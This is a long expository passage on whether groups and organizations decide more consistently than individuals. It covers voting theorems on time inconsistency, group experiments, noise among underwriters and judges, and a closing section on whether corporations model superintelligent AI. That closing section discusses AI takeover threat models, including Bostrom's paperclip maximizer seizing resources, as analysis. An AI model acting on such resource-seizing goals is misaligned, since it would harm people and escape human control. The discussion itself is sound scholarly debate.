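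Jackson and Yariv proved that if members' discount factors differ at all, any way of combining their preferences into a single measure of value for the group is time-inconsistent, provided it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. The inconsistency therefore isn't caused by adding up values. Jackson and Yariv also showed that voting leads to cycles unless the available plans are severely restricted. For example, three owners with yearly discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 could vote for one payment plan from their firm over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

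| Plan | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 now, 100 next year | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| B: 135 next year | 27 | 67.5 | 108 |
| C: 40 now, 100 in two years | 44 | 65 | 104 |

Two of the three owners prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all payments fell on the same two dates, the owner with the middle discount factor would be on the winning side of every vote, and the firm would act as consistently as that owner. With a third date, this is no longer guaranteed.

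### Whether the group may change its weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that a group with different discount factors can be consistent after all. They distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that the group prefers today is still the one it prefers tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks plans for the future in the same way whatever the date is.
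- Stationarity: on any one date, the group's choice between two plans stays the same if it delays both equally.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. As a pair, Constantine and Patience lack stationarity, since today they would choose 10 over 15 but would choose the 15 if both amounts came a day later. They therefore cannot have both time invariance and time consistency. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so they concluded that the couple must be inconsistent. Millner and Heal instead give up time invariance and keep consistency.

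To do this, the couple have to change each person's weight as time passes. If they start with equal weights, Constantine's weight after t days should be proportional to 0.5ᵗ and Patience's to 0.8ᵗ. On the second day, taking 10 is worth 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13, and waiting is worth 15 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 13.35. These are the same totals as the day before, so the couple keep to their plan.

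The drawback is that Constantine soon has almost no influence, with a weight of less than 1 percent after ten days. Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair, using the example of twin sisters who inherit equal shares of a fortune. After ten years the impatient twin has spent much more of hers. A planner who always gave the sisters equal weight would now divide the remaining money equally, taking some of the careful twin's savings. Most people would find that unjust, because the impatient twin has already had her share of the enjoyment. A planner who reduces her weight over time is in effect judging both lives as a whole from the day of the inheritance.

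This defence works best when the same people stay in the group. Suppose Constantine leaves after five days and an equally impatient newcomer replaces him. She has enjoyed none of the early benefits, yet the formula gives her less than 9 percent of the weight. Millner and Heal recognise this difficulty for a country deciding how fast to extract its oil. Each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so they expect time invariance, and therefore reversals, to describe such decisions better. Most firms and ministries have some continuity and some turnover. Partners who founded a firm together resemble the twins, while a board whose members serve for three years is closer to the country with the oil.

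The dispute also affects how to interpret an experiment in which Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose between payment plans for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of them showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent chose consistently. But according to Millner and Heal, the participants only made single choices between fixed plans and were never asked to reconsider at a later date. The experiment therefore tested stationarity (whether a choice stays the same when all payments are delayed equally) rather than whether people would keep to a plan. Field data on present bias in groups raise similar questions.

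### What each way out costs

Letting one person decide avoids all the theorems, but it defeats much of the purpose, because the group is then only as coherent as its chief executive, and individuals are erratic. A successor may also be less patient and drop the previous chief executive's plans. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which directors step in only when the members' views conflict, and members can appeal or revolt. This keeps the group consistent in those cases and lets everyone's opinion count in the others.

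Courts and committees can instead vote on premises and derive the conclusion, which gives up systematicity. Someone then has to choose the premises, and people may disagree about which statements are reasons and which are conclusions. Members can also manipulate the result. Judge 1, who thinks the defendant owes nothing, can secure that verdict by voting insincerely that there was no valid contract.

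When a group uses earlier decisions as premises for later ones, the order of the decisions also affects the outcome. If the party had voted on other spending in June and on defence in September, it would have refused more money for defence. Its policy would have been different but just as consistent. This complicates the contrast between an agent and a coalition, since a group can consistently pursue a goal that it has only because of the order in which it voted.

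Restricting the agenda is easier in the short run. The court could vote only on liability and give no reasons, and the ministry could consider only two sites. But lawyers could not tell from the verdict how the court would treat the next contract, and whoever picked the two sites would have great power over the result. The restriction also does not last, because past decisions accumulate and become connected to new ones.

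An organization can also divide its decisions among departments, but this may produce new circular rankings. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving people the final say over their own affairs can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose a firm's production department chooses between cheap and durable materials, and its sales department decides whether to offer a discount. Production prefers cheap materials and sales prefers a discount, whatever the other does. If each has its way, the firm sells cheap goods at a discount, although both departments would rather sell durable goods at full price. A superior can give both what they want by overruling them, but they then lose their independence.

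A group can also avoid contradictions by requiring a larger majority and leaving some questions unanswered. If more than two thirds of the members must support each of three connected statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. The statements must then be consistent with one another, provided that each member's views are consistent. In general, each of k connected statements needs support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members. A group with ten connected questions therefore needs over 90 percent support for each answer and will often decide nothing.

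Selecting like-minded members reduces disagreement, and a group's judgments can be consistent even if its members don't agree completely. Majority voting among an odd number of people is consistent if they can line up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand on one side of those who reject it. The group then holds exactly the opinions of the person in the middle. Time preferences require much closer agreement, because any difference in patience is enough for Jackson and Yariv's result. Copies of one AI model might start with the same preferences and so avoid both problems at first. But a group of people with similar views has fewer chances to catch its members' mistakes, as the earlier calculation for reviewers with shared errors showed.

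Finally, a group can limit its own later choices. Constantine and Patience could put the money in an account that stays closed until the third day, just as a parliament can write pension rights into a statute. Jackson and Yariv think groups without a dictator must either use such devices or expect to reverse their plans. But a commitment strong enough to prevent a reversal may also prevent people from responding to something new, such as a leaking roof on the second day, and it can bind people who had no part in making it.

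### Whether overruling its members makes a group an agent

Pettit uses the discursive dilemma to argue that group agents exist. A group with a lasting purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and its past judgments will imply answers to some new questions. If the group lets its current majority contradict those answers, its actions will conflict and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. It must therefore impose consistency on its judgments as a group, which Pettit calls collectivizing reason. It may occasionally do so by revising an old commitment, but nobody could rely on a group that always did. So it must sometimes act on a conclusion that most or even all of its members reject.

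If the workers vote on the premises and give up their pay rise, the company judges the sacrifice worthwhile even though no worker does. This is a problem for a common view, defended by the philosopher Anthony Quinton, that saying a group believes something only means that all or most of its members believe it. Pettit adds that a group that keeps its judgments and intentions consistent, and acts on them, behaves like an agent in every relevant respect. He finds no good reason to deny that it is one.

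The argument against Quinton succeeds, but a gap between a group and its members is not enough for agency. A spreadsheet that averages examiners' marks can pass a candidate whom every examiner would have failed, if each of them gave a low mark on a different paper. The spreadsheet has no goals, and it would go on calculating if its results contradicted each other. A group agent also doesn't need to overrule its members in practice. If a board's members happen to line up from cautious to bold, it can stay consistent for decades by majority vote. Pettit's case depends on whether the group would correct itself if a contradiction arose. Overruling a majority is good evidence that it would, because doing so requires a sacrifice.

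Pettit's claim that purposive groups must correct themselves is less secure. Some political parties win elections after promising both lower taxes and more spending. The heater firm kept operating with goals its directors never reconciled. Pettit accepts that groups may sometimes tolerate an inconsistency, but doubts that they could generally do so and still be effective. How much inconsistency an organization can survive depends on its rivals, its resources and how closely others watch it. The argument therefore shows what a group has to do to be an agent, but not how many organizations do it.

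It also matters who enforces the consistency. The three workers could repeal their procedure as soon as they saw the result. If they keep it, Spiegel could still explain the outcome by what individuals want, since each worker may value a reliable procedure more than this year's pay. Moen could add that the worker whose only doubt is about the guard can block the sacrifice by voting that the loss is unbearable.

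Both replies are harder to defend in a large organization, where different people settle different premises. Suppose engineers judge the danger, a laboratory tests the guard and accountants decide what the company can afford. None of them votes on the sacrifice, and a manager who receives three positive reports orders the guard. The engineers may think the company cannot afford it and the accountants may think it useless, but neither group can easily manipulate a decision that depends on reports they have not seen. Simon's division of decision premises lets an organization reach conclusions that few of its members would have reached, without overruling any vote on those conclusions. Predicting the order would require knowing who holds which office as well as what each person thinks about the guard.

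Rovane, who also believes in group agents, rejects a different part of Pettit's account. Rovane holds that groups of people can become agents by reasoning together, but that a group's will is not a function of its members' individual views. If that is right, the theorems limit voting rules and similar procedures but do not limit group agency in the same way. People discussing what their hospital should do, given its budget and duties, may settle on an answer without first forming separate opinions for a rule to combine.

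## Evidence on whether groups and organizations decide more consistently than individuals

The theorems show that groups can be inconsistent, but not how often they are. Discussion may let a hospital board avoid a contradiction that a vote would have produced. Economists and psychologists have compared groups with individuals in many experiments, but most used groups of two to five strangers who worked together briefly, without offices, files or a long history. Other researchers have measured how consistently real organizations decide, but usually not how consistently the same people would decide alone.

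### Problems with a right answer

Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed the experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* and found that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, reviewed 25 years of research on games such as the prisoner's dilemma and similarly found that groups act more like the rational, selfish players the theory assumes than individuals do.

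Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) describes one of these games, the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average of the others' numbers. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best choice is 25. If they all reason this way and pick 25, the best choice is about 12, and players who keep repeating this reasoning end up at zero. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, which suggests that they reason a little further.

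The same way of thinking costs groups money in the trust game. Suppose the first player has 10 dollars and sends all of it to the second. The experimenter triples it to 30, and if the second player returns half, each ends up with 15. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing and keeps the 10. Groups send and return less than individuals do.

Both games measure how closely a player's choices fit the one goal the theory assumes, earning as much as possible. They don't apply any of the four tests. A group that always returned half the money would be less selfish but just as coherent.

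Another experiment comes closer to measuring coherence, because it tests whether people's beliefs are consistent with each other. Participants read about Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and then say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran this experiment in 1983, 85 percent of participants chose the second.

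Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, put the question to 361 students in California. Some answered alone, while others first discussed it with one or two people. Everyone gave their own answer, so no aggregation rule was involved. Some of the students could earn $4 for a correct answer.

| Percentage who answered wrongly | Alone | In pairs | In threes |
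|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for a right answer | 58 | 48 | 26 |
| Prediction if one right member convinces the rest | 58 | 34 | 20 |
| 4 dollars for a right answer | 33 | 13 | 10 |
| Prediction if one right member convinces the rest | 33 | 11 | 4 |

The predictions assume that a group goes wrong only if every member would have gone wrong alone, so if each person errs with probability q, a group of n errs with probability qⁿ. Discussion helped a good deal, but less than predicted, so some students who saw the answer must have failed to convince their partners. Money also helped, and students working alone with 4 dollars at stake did nearly as well as unpaid students who discussed the question with two others. The wording mattered too, since only 36 percent of unpaid students working alone made the mistake when Linda's description left out the word "single".

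*Effort and Performance* reports a stronger effect. Groups whose members could talk and shared the payoff did as well as their best member would have done alone. This finding mainly concerns capability, but capability is hard to separate from consistency in problems like the Linda problem, where a consistent answer is also the correct one.

### Choices without a right answer

Discussion helps less when nobody can prove anybody wrong. In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) tested problems with and without provably wrong answers on 156 students in Rotterdam, divided into groups of three. All the students first chose between lotteries alone. Then 21 groups decided by majority, 18 had to agree unanimously, and the students in the other 13 kept choosing alone. At the end, everyone chose alone again.

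Some of the problems had a right answer that was easy to miss. One lottery paid 35 euros with a probability of 20 percent, 30 euros with 5 percent and 5 euros with 15 percent. The other paid 35 euros with 25 percent, 10 euros with 10 percent and 5 euros with 5 percent. The second is better whatever anyone thinks about risk, because it is the first with some of the prizes raised. But the first looks better at a glance, because its middle prize is 30 euros instead of 10.

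Students picked the better lottery 43 percent of the time when alone and 64 percent of the time when they then decided in groups by majority. Students who decided alone throughout improved only from 43 to 49 percent. The gain came from the nearly 40 percent of groups in which somebody explained why one lottery was better. Members of those groups were also more likely to choose well when they were alone again.

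Other problems tested whether people treat risk the same way in two related choices. For example, someone might first choose between 18 euros for certain and an 80 percent chance of 24 euros. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so it is between a 25 percent chance of 18 euros and a 20 percent chance of 24. This amounts to a one-in-four chance of facing the first choice, so expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires the same answer both times. Many people choose the 18 euros the first time and the chance of 24 the second. Like the trade-off test, this problem tests whether people apply one rate of exchange between money and risk to both decisions.

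Groups did worse than students working alone. In the middle stage, 39 percent of the individuals' choice pairs showed this switch from safe to risky, compared with 56 percent for majority groups and 59 percent for unanimous groups. Voting can make a group switch even if no member changes their mind.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Member 2 | Risky | Risky |
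| Member 3 | Safe | Risky |
| Majority | Safe | Risky |

If one member of a group of three always plays safe, one always takes the risk and one switches, the group will switch under majority rule even though two of its members are consistent. The discursive dilemma works in much the same way. If 30 percent of a population always plays safe, 30 percent always takes the risk and 40 percent switches, then 57 percent of randomly drawn groups of three will switch. Baillon and colleagues checked whether this explained their result by applying majority rule to the choices students had made alone before any discussion. Among the students who later joined majority groups, the switch appeared in 39 percent of individual choice pairs but in about half of the simulated votes.

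In a related problem from the same experiment, however, groups were only about as consistent as individuals, and Baillon and colleagues cite three earlier studies that also found no difference. Some economists also deny that the switch is a mistake, because a person may reasonably value certainty for its own sake. A more direct comparison would check whether a long series of choices fits any stable set of preferences. *Collective Rationality* (Cai 2025) is a registered trial of this sort, in which people choose between risky options alone and again after group discussion.

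### Plans and the day they fall due

Two experiments using the time test had opposite results. In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits, an ordinary part of their job, between a day one week ahead and a day two weeks ahead. The researchers varied how many later visits replaced each postponed one, from less than one to more than one. When the earlier day arrived, the workers faced the same choice again. Each worker decided both alone and in a randomly matched pair, and the researchers carried out one of the decisions, which gave the workers a reason to answer honestly.

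When the day arrived, individuals assigned it about 9 percent fewer visits than they had planned a week before, and pairs assigned it about 13 percent fewer. The pair's behaviour depended mostly on the partner who was more inclined to put work off. Differences in patience between the partners also mattered, as the theorem on time inconsistency would suggest, although these workers changed their plans even when they decided alone.

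Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, found the reverse with 60 participants in France. They asked each person how much money received soon would be as good as 100 euros four weeks later, and repeated such questions in three sessions four weeks apart. The participants also answered in groups of five, with 500 euros to share equally. Before each group decision, members saw one another's anonymous answers in four straw polls. The members then voted, and the middle answer counted for everyone.

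The groups' answers moved by less than 1 percent between sessions. Individuals' answers moved by about 3 percent in one of the two comparisons, a statistically significant change. Unusually, they moved toward greater patience as the date came closer, whereas the health workers moved toward putting work off.

Consistency was also easy for the groups, because ten of the twelve mostly refused to take less money to get it sooner, and anyone who always refuses passes the time test. Only 30 percent of individuals were as patient. The procedure seems to have produced the groups' consistency, because the inconsistency returned when the researchers simply combined the members' private answers. Impatient members saw the others' patient answers and moved toward them.

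The results may differ because the groups had to decide different things. Somebody who wants to wait for 500 euros has a good argument, since no bank pays comparable interest for four weeks, but nobody has an equally good argument about how tired a colleague will be on the day of the visits. This would fit the Rotterdam results, in which discussion helped mainly when one side could prove its case. But the two experiments also differed in group size, country and procedure. Chaudhry and Hussain add that money is a poor measure of patience, because participants can borrow or save outside the experiment or may doubt that the researchers will pay.

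### Groups that advise on war

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues tested whether groups correct biases that make governments too ready to fight. People tend to read hostile intentions into an opponent's actions, to like a peace proposal less when the enemy offers it, and to gamble when they are losing. In three large experiments, groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Bias did not differ significantly between groups where a leader decided and groups where members decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people.

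In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne said her team's research challenges the idea that groups are a panacea. Kertzer applied the research to Vladimir Putin, who might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than expected. Consulting a group would probably not have restrained him.

Two of these biases fail something like the same-case test, because the response to a proposal depends on who made it, or the response to a gamble depends on how it was described. Some of the difference in response to an enemy's proposal may be sensible, since enemies seldom offer terms that hurt them and suspicion can be justified. The finding also agrees with the earlier arithmetic of reviewers who share an opinion, since adding people does not correct an error they all make.

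Unlike most laboratory work, these experiments gave some groups a hierarchy. But the experiments still lacked the other features that Simon and Weber relied on, such as a manual, a file of past cases or a colleague whose job was to question the estimate.

### Underwriters and asylum judges

Real organizations have all of these things, and some still fail the same-case test badly. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at a large insurance company. Its underwriters, who set the price of insurance for business customers, independently priced the same realistic cases. For pairs of underwriters, the researchers then divided the difference between the two prices by their average.

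The insurer's executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same case to differ typically by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent. Prices of 9,500 and 16,700 dollars differ by that much, because the gap of 7,200 dollars is 55 percent of their average, 13,100 dollars. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost the company, the median difference was 43 percent. One executive estimated that the underwriters' noise cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because prices that are too high lose customers and prices that are too low lose money.

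The executives were surprised because only one underwriter normally sees each case, so nothing in the company's files would have revealed the disagreement. An organization's leaders can therefore believe for decades that it applies one policy when each underwriter applies a different one.

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found even larger differences among United States immigration judges, who decide asylum claims alone under a single national law. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88 percent. The judges heard different cases, but courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so judges with many Colombian applicants should receive about the same mixture of strong and weak claims.

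Some of the variation followed the judges' personal characteristics. Female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of their cases and male judges in 37 percent. This also matters for the staff test, because replacing a judge can change the court's policy toward a whole nationality even though the law, the office and the files stay the same. Appeals could in principle narrow such gaps, but by the time of the study the government had made it easier for a single member of the appeals board to uphold a decision without giving reasons.

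These two organizations are probably noisier than most, because researchers look for noise where professionals use a lot of judgment and mistakes have serious consequences. A pensions agency whose clerks check birth certificates against a register would show much less noise in the same audit. But the studies do establish that training, shared rules and a hierarchy are not enough to make people decide alike when the rules leave the main question open.

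### Lives and shampoo

The evidence on the trade-off test comes mostly from comparing departments. One example is the gap between medicine and toxin control described earlier. Tengs and colleagues also grouped measures by the federal agency responsible for them. The median cost of saving a year of life was $23,000 for the Federal Aviation Administration, $88,000 for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and $7.6 million for the Environmental Protection Agency, about 330 times the aviation figure.

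Heinzerling's objections to the wider project apply here too, and the agencies work under different statutes, some of which limit their freedom to weigh costs against lives. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to reconcile with a single price on a year of life. Many individuals are inconsistent too, buying expensive organic vegetables but driving without a seat belt. Tengs and colleagues did not measure what individuals pay to protect themselves, so their figures cannot show whether the state is less coherent than its citizens.

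Retail chains set prices too consistently. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied 73 chains of supermarkets, drugstores and mass merchandisers. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in every store, even though the stores' customers differed widely in income and in how many other shops they could go to. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that this cost the median chain about $16 million in profit a year.

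Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs a chain 2 dollars. At a price of p dollars, a store in a rich district sells 100 − 10p bottles a week and a store in a poor district sells 60 − 10p. The most profitable prices are 6 dollars in the rich district and 4 in the poor one, which earn weekly profits of 160 and 40 dollars. If the chain has to set one price, the most profitable is 5 dollars, which earns 150 and 30. Uniform pricing therefore costs the chain 20 dollars a week.

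Such a chain does extremely well on the same-case test if a bottle of shampoo counts as the same case wherever it is sold. If the same bottle counts as a different case in each district, the chain treats different cases alike and makes the same mistake every week, so its errors are almost entirely bias, with hardly any variance.

There may be a good reason to accept this. In the example, a price that is wrong by d dollars costs a store 10d² dollars a week, so the uniform price, which is wrong by 1 dollar in each store, costs each store 10 dollars. If head office instead let local managers set prices, and they were right on average but missed by 1.50 dollars in a typical week, each store would lose 10 × 1.5² = 22.50 dollars. A chain that distrusts its managers' judgment could therefore choose uniformity deliberately. But the industry insiders whom DellaVigna and Gentzkow consulted gave less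 calculated reasons, often managerial inertia and a worry that varying prices would damage the brand.

### A survey of 60 entities

Unlike these studies, Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey was a rough test of whether more capable organizations are more coherent. Four people listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both listed and ranked entities, so there were 14 participants. All had or were working toward a doctorate, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning, and none knew the hypothesis.

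The coherence question covered how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed goal, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each kind of entity, including organizations, animals and AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and the results suggestive. The people who ranked intelligence largely agreed, but the coherence rankings varied widely, which suggests that participants understood the question differently. Comparisons between kinds of entity are even less reliable. At least one person ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual human, reasoning that organizations are made of humans.

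The survey cannot confirm Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that internal rules make organizations more coherent than people. Sohl-Dickstein thought that if this is true, people who want large AI systems might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make each model more powerful. Another suggestion was that sufficiently intelligent beings may use their intelligence to become more coherent, and that people may be doing this when they set up an organization with a mission.

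Critics have given several reasons why the pattern among organizations might be misleading. One is that people may list only well-known organizations. Suppose that out of 100 organizations, 25 are both smart and coherent, 25 only smart, 25 only coherent and 25 neither, so the two qualities are unrelated. If an organization needs at least one of these qualities to become well known, the last 25 are left off the list. Half of the 50 smart organizations that remain are coherent, compared with all 25 of the others. Anyone who ranked this list would conclude that intelligence makes organizations less coherent.

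A second criticism is that people answering the question may have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A thermostat seems coherent because one sentence describes everything it does. A university teaches, does research, runs a hospital and fields a football team, so no short description fits it. That makes it complicated, but it is incoherent only if these activities interfere with one another, as they would if the football team's debts closed the hospital. People who ranked entities by how easily they could describe them would rank the university near the bottom whether or not its activities conflicted. Sohl-Dickstein raised a related doubt, that well-planned actions can look incoherent to observers who do not understand them.

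One sympathetic critic thought the participants had still noticed something real. Google can do much more today than it could with fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less coherent. Ten people in one room know what the others are working on and can settle a disagreement over lunch. A company of more than 100,000 has more teams than anyone could list, and some of them make products that compete with each other.

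If so, this need not make a large organization less effective. Google has more than 10,000 times as many employees as it did then. Sohl-Dickstein's rule is to multiply capability by coherence. If we assume for simplicity that capability grows in proportion to staff, Google's coherence would have had to fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its old level to cancel the gain. Critics made the same point about the United States Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that everyone has to obey. They concluded that a powerful AI system could also do great harm without being especially coherent. In 2026, Hägele and colleagues published measurements on AI models that used data on errors instead of the participants' impressions.

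### Comparing an organization with its own members

These studies suggest that consistency depends more on the procedure and the kind of decision than on whether one person or a group decides. Groups did better when a member could prove that an answer was right, or when straw polls pulled everyone toward the same answer. They did worse when majority voting combined different attitudes to risk, or when the more impatient partner got their way. Among real organizations, a retail chain can hold one price across hundreds of stores, while an insurance company with manuals and training can have underwriters whose judgments differ by half.

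Laboratory groups are also a poor guide to organizations. Their members are never replaced, so none of these experiments applies to the staff test. The groups lack the division of labour that lets a pensions clerk apply a policy without having an opinion about it. Studies of organizations report how much underwriters or judges disagree, but almost none measures how consistent the same people would be on their own.

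Such a comparison is harder than it sounds, because it is easy to set up so that the organization can only lose. Suppose each underwriter's prices for one case vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, and the underwriters' average prices for that case differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2,000. If the company sends each case to an underwriter at random, the variances add up:

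1,000² + 2,000² = 5,000,000,

which gives a standard deviation of about 2,236 dollars. The company is more than twice as noisy as any of its underwriters. Even if the underwriters agreed perfectly on average, the company would only equal them. No organization that gives each case to one randomly chosen person can beat its average member on this measure.

A company can price more consistently than its individual underwriters by having several of them judge each case. If it averaged the prices of five underwriters, chosen afresh each time and working independently, the variance would fall to 5,000,000/5 = 1,000,000 and the standard deviation to 1,000 dollars, the same as each underwriter's own. With six or more, the company would be more consistent than any of them. But this multiplies the cost of every decision, so companies usually rely on rules instead.

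The calculation does not show the effect of rules separately, because the 1,000 and the 2,000 already include it. Without the company's manual and training, each underwriter might have varied by 3,000 dollars from day to day. The company, at 2,236 dollars, would then be more consistent than its members would have been without those rules, though less consistent than they are now. Individuals can vary that much. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, each developer's two estimates differed by 71 percent on average.

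An insurance company could test fairly cheaply how much of its consistency comes from its rules. It could give the same files to its experienced underwriters, with the manual, and to equally experienced people from outside, without it. A month later, it could give everyone the files again in a different order and with the names changed. Comparing the two rounds would show how much each person varies, and comparing the two groups would show how much the rules contribute.

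The trade-off and time tests need a measure that applies to both people and organizations. Sohl-Dickstein proposed the share of a scarce resource, such as a person's time or an organization's money or staff, that an entity spends on things unrelated to its purpose. Someone would still have to decide which things are unrelated. If a charity spends a third of its staff time raising money, its share would depend heavily on whether fundraising counts as neglecting its mission or funding it.

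## Whether corporations are a good model of superintelligent AI

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI that manages a factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources to do so and eventually concludes that humans are in the way. An organization that spent nothing on anything unrelated to its purpose would resemble this AI. Several writers have argued that corporations are already something like this paperclip maximizer.

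In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk from December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. Whatever a company sells, it has to bring in revenue, or it will go bust or a bigger company will take it over. It keeps its employees only while they do their jobs more efficiently than software would, and it can replace even its chief executive.

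That same month another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, published an essay that *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes at length. Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and turns the earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. He had found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this without considering whether it was a good idea. But people already live among machines without insight, Chiang wrote, and "we just call them corporations". He added that their managers may have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

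The political scientist David Runciman extends the comparison to states in *The Handover* (2023). He starts with Thomas Hobbes, who called the state an artificial man in 1651, and argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents with powers no human has. Their spread, which he calls the "First Singularity", made people richer and helped them live longer, but these agents also fought global wars and exploited colonies.

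Writers have drawn three different conclusions from the comparison:

- Corporations are the real danger. Chiang worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers had taken a similar view in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), which calls the risk of a robot takeover very small and asks how to make corporations behave responsibly.
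- People have survived corporations, so AI may be less dangerous than many researchers fear. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave the most careful version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022).
- Governments have learned to regulate corporations, so they could use similar tools on AI. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed this in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023).

### What each conclusion needs

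Chiang's conclusion does not follow, because a resemblance between corporations and AI cannot show that AI is safe. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that does not show that engineers will never build a fusion plant. If corporations do harm because they pursue a number without regard to people, an AI that pursued a number in the same way would probably do harm too.

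Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that AI was only an illustration. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also suggested that the fear of AI reflects the attitudes of Silicon Valley billionaires more than any real threat. Alexander answered that the fear came mainly from Bostrom at Oxford and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the billionaires took it up later. Chiang's other reason for calm was his judgment, about the AI of 2017, that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had mastered the board game Go, were of no use in the physical world.

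Grace's argument is harder to dismiss. According to a common argument for expecting disaster, superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, and most of those goals would be disastrous for people, because human values are hard to specify and almost any goal gives a system reasons to seize resources. The systems would then get their way because they would be so much more intelligent than people. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that most of the steps still seem to apply, although hardly anyone expects corporations to wipe out humanity. So the original argument must leave something out. Corporations may be harmless enough because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, people who fear AI have to show that it will lack whichever of these features keeps corporations harmless.

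Grace is asking for a better argument, and she still regards the risk of an AI catastrophe as a reasonable concern. One could answer her by finding a property that makes superintelligence dangerous and that corporations lack. O'Reilly's proposal, by contrast, requires that the tools work on corporations for reasons that also hold for AI.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines so many minds that it far outperforms any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, has applied this scheme to corporations. The comparison is fair only if the corporation consists of people, because including one that uses advanced AI would partly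 compare AI with itself.

Corporations lack speed. A firm cannot write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Suppose checking the design of a bridge takes 1,000 hours, of which 900 can be divided among engineers and 100 have to be done in order, because each step uses the result of the last. Nine engineers would finish in 200 hours and 900 in 101, but no number of them could finish in less than 100. Software that worked a hundred times as fast as an engineer would finish the whole job in 10 hours.

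People can often control corporations because corporations react slowly, which gives courts and parliaments time to respond. This counts against the analogy and weakens both Grace's and O'Reilly's conclusions.

Corporations resemble superintelligent AI more closely in how much work they can do. A firm can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But it has this advantage only on work that can be divided among people. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, illustrates this limit with three cases.

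Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, because specialists can work on the wings, engines and electronics separately. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, when no program could yet beat the best professionals, it would have lost to the world champion. It could have picked the strongest player on its staff, but thousands of colleagues could not have made that player much stronger. Similarly, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a team of people from around the world, who voted on their moves over the internet.

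A single game against the strongest player alive is weak evidence, because the voters may have played much better together than most of them could have alone and still lost. But the result fits the earlier experiments in which groups did about as well as their best member. Arbital adds that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, but it gives no measurements for this.

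The difference matters most for the quality of plans. A firm can ask many people for a plan and choose the best. Suppose the plans' values are normally distributed, with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million.

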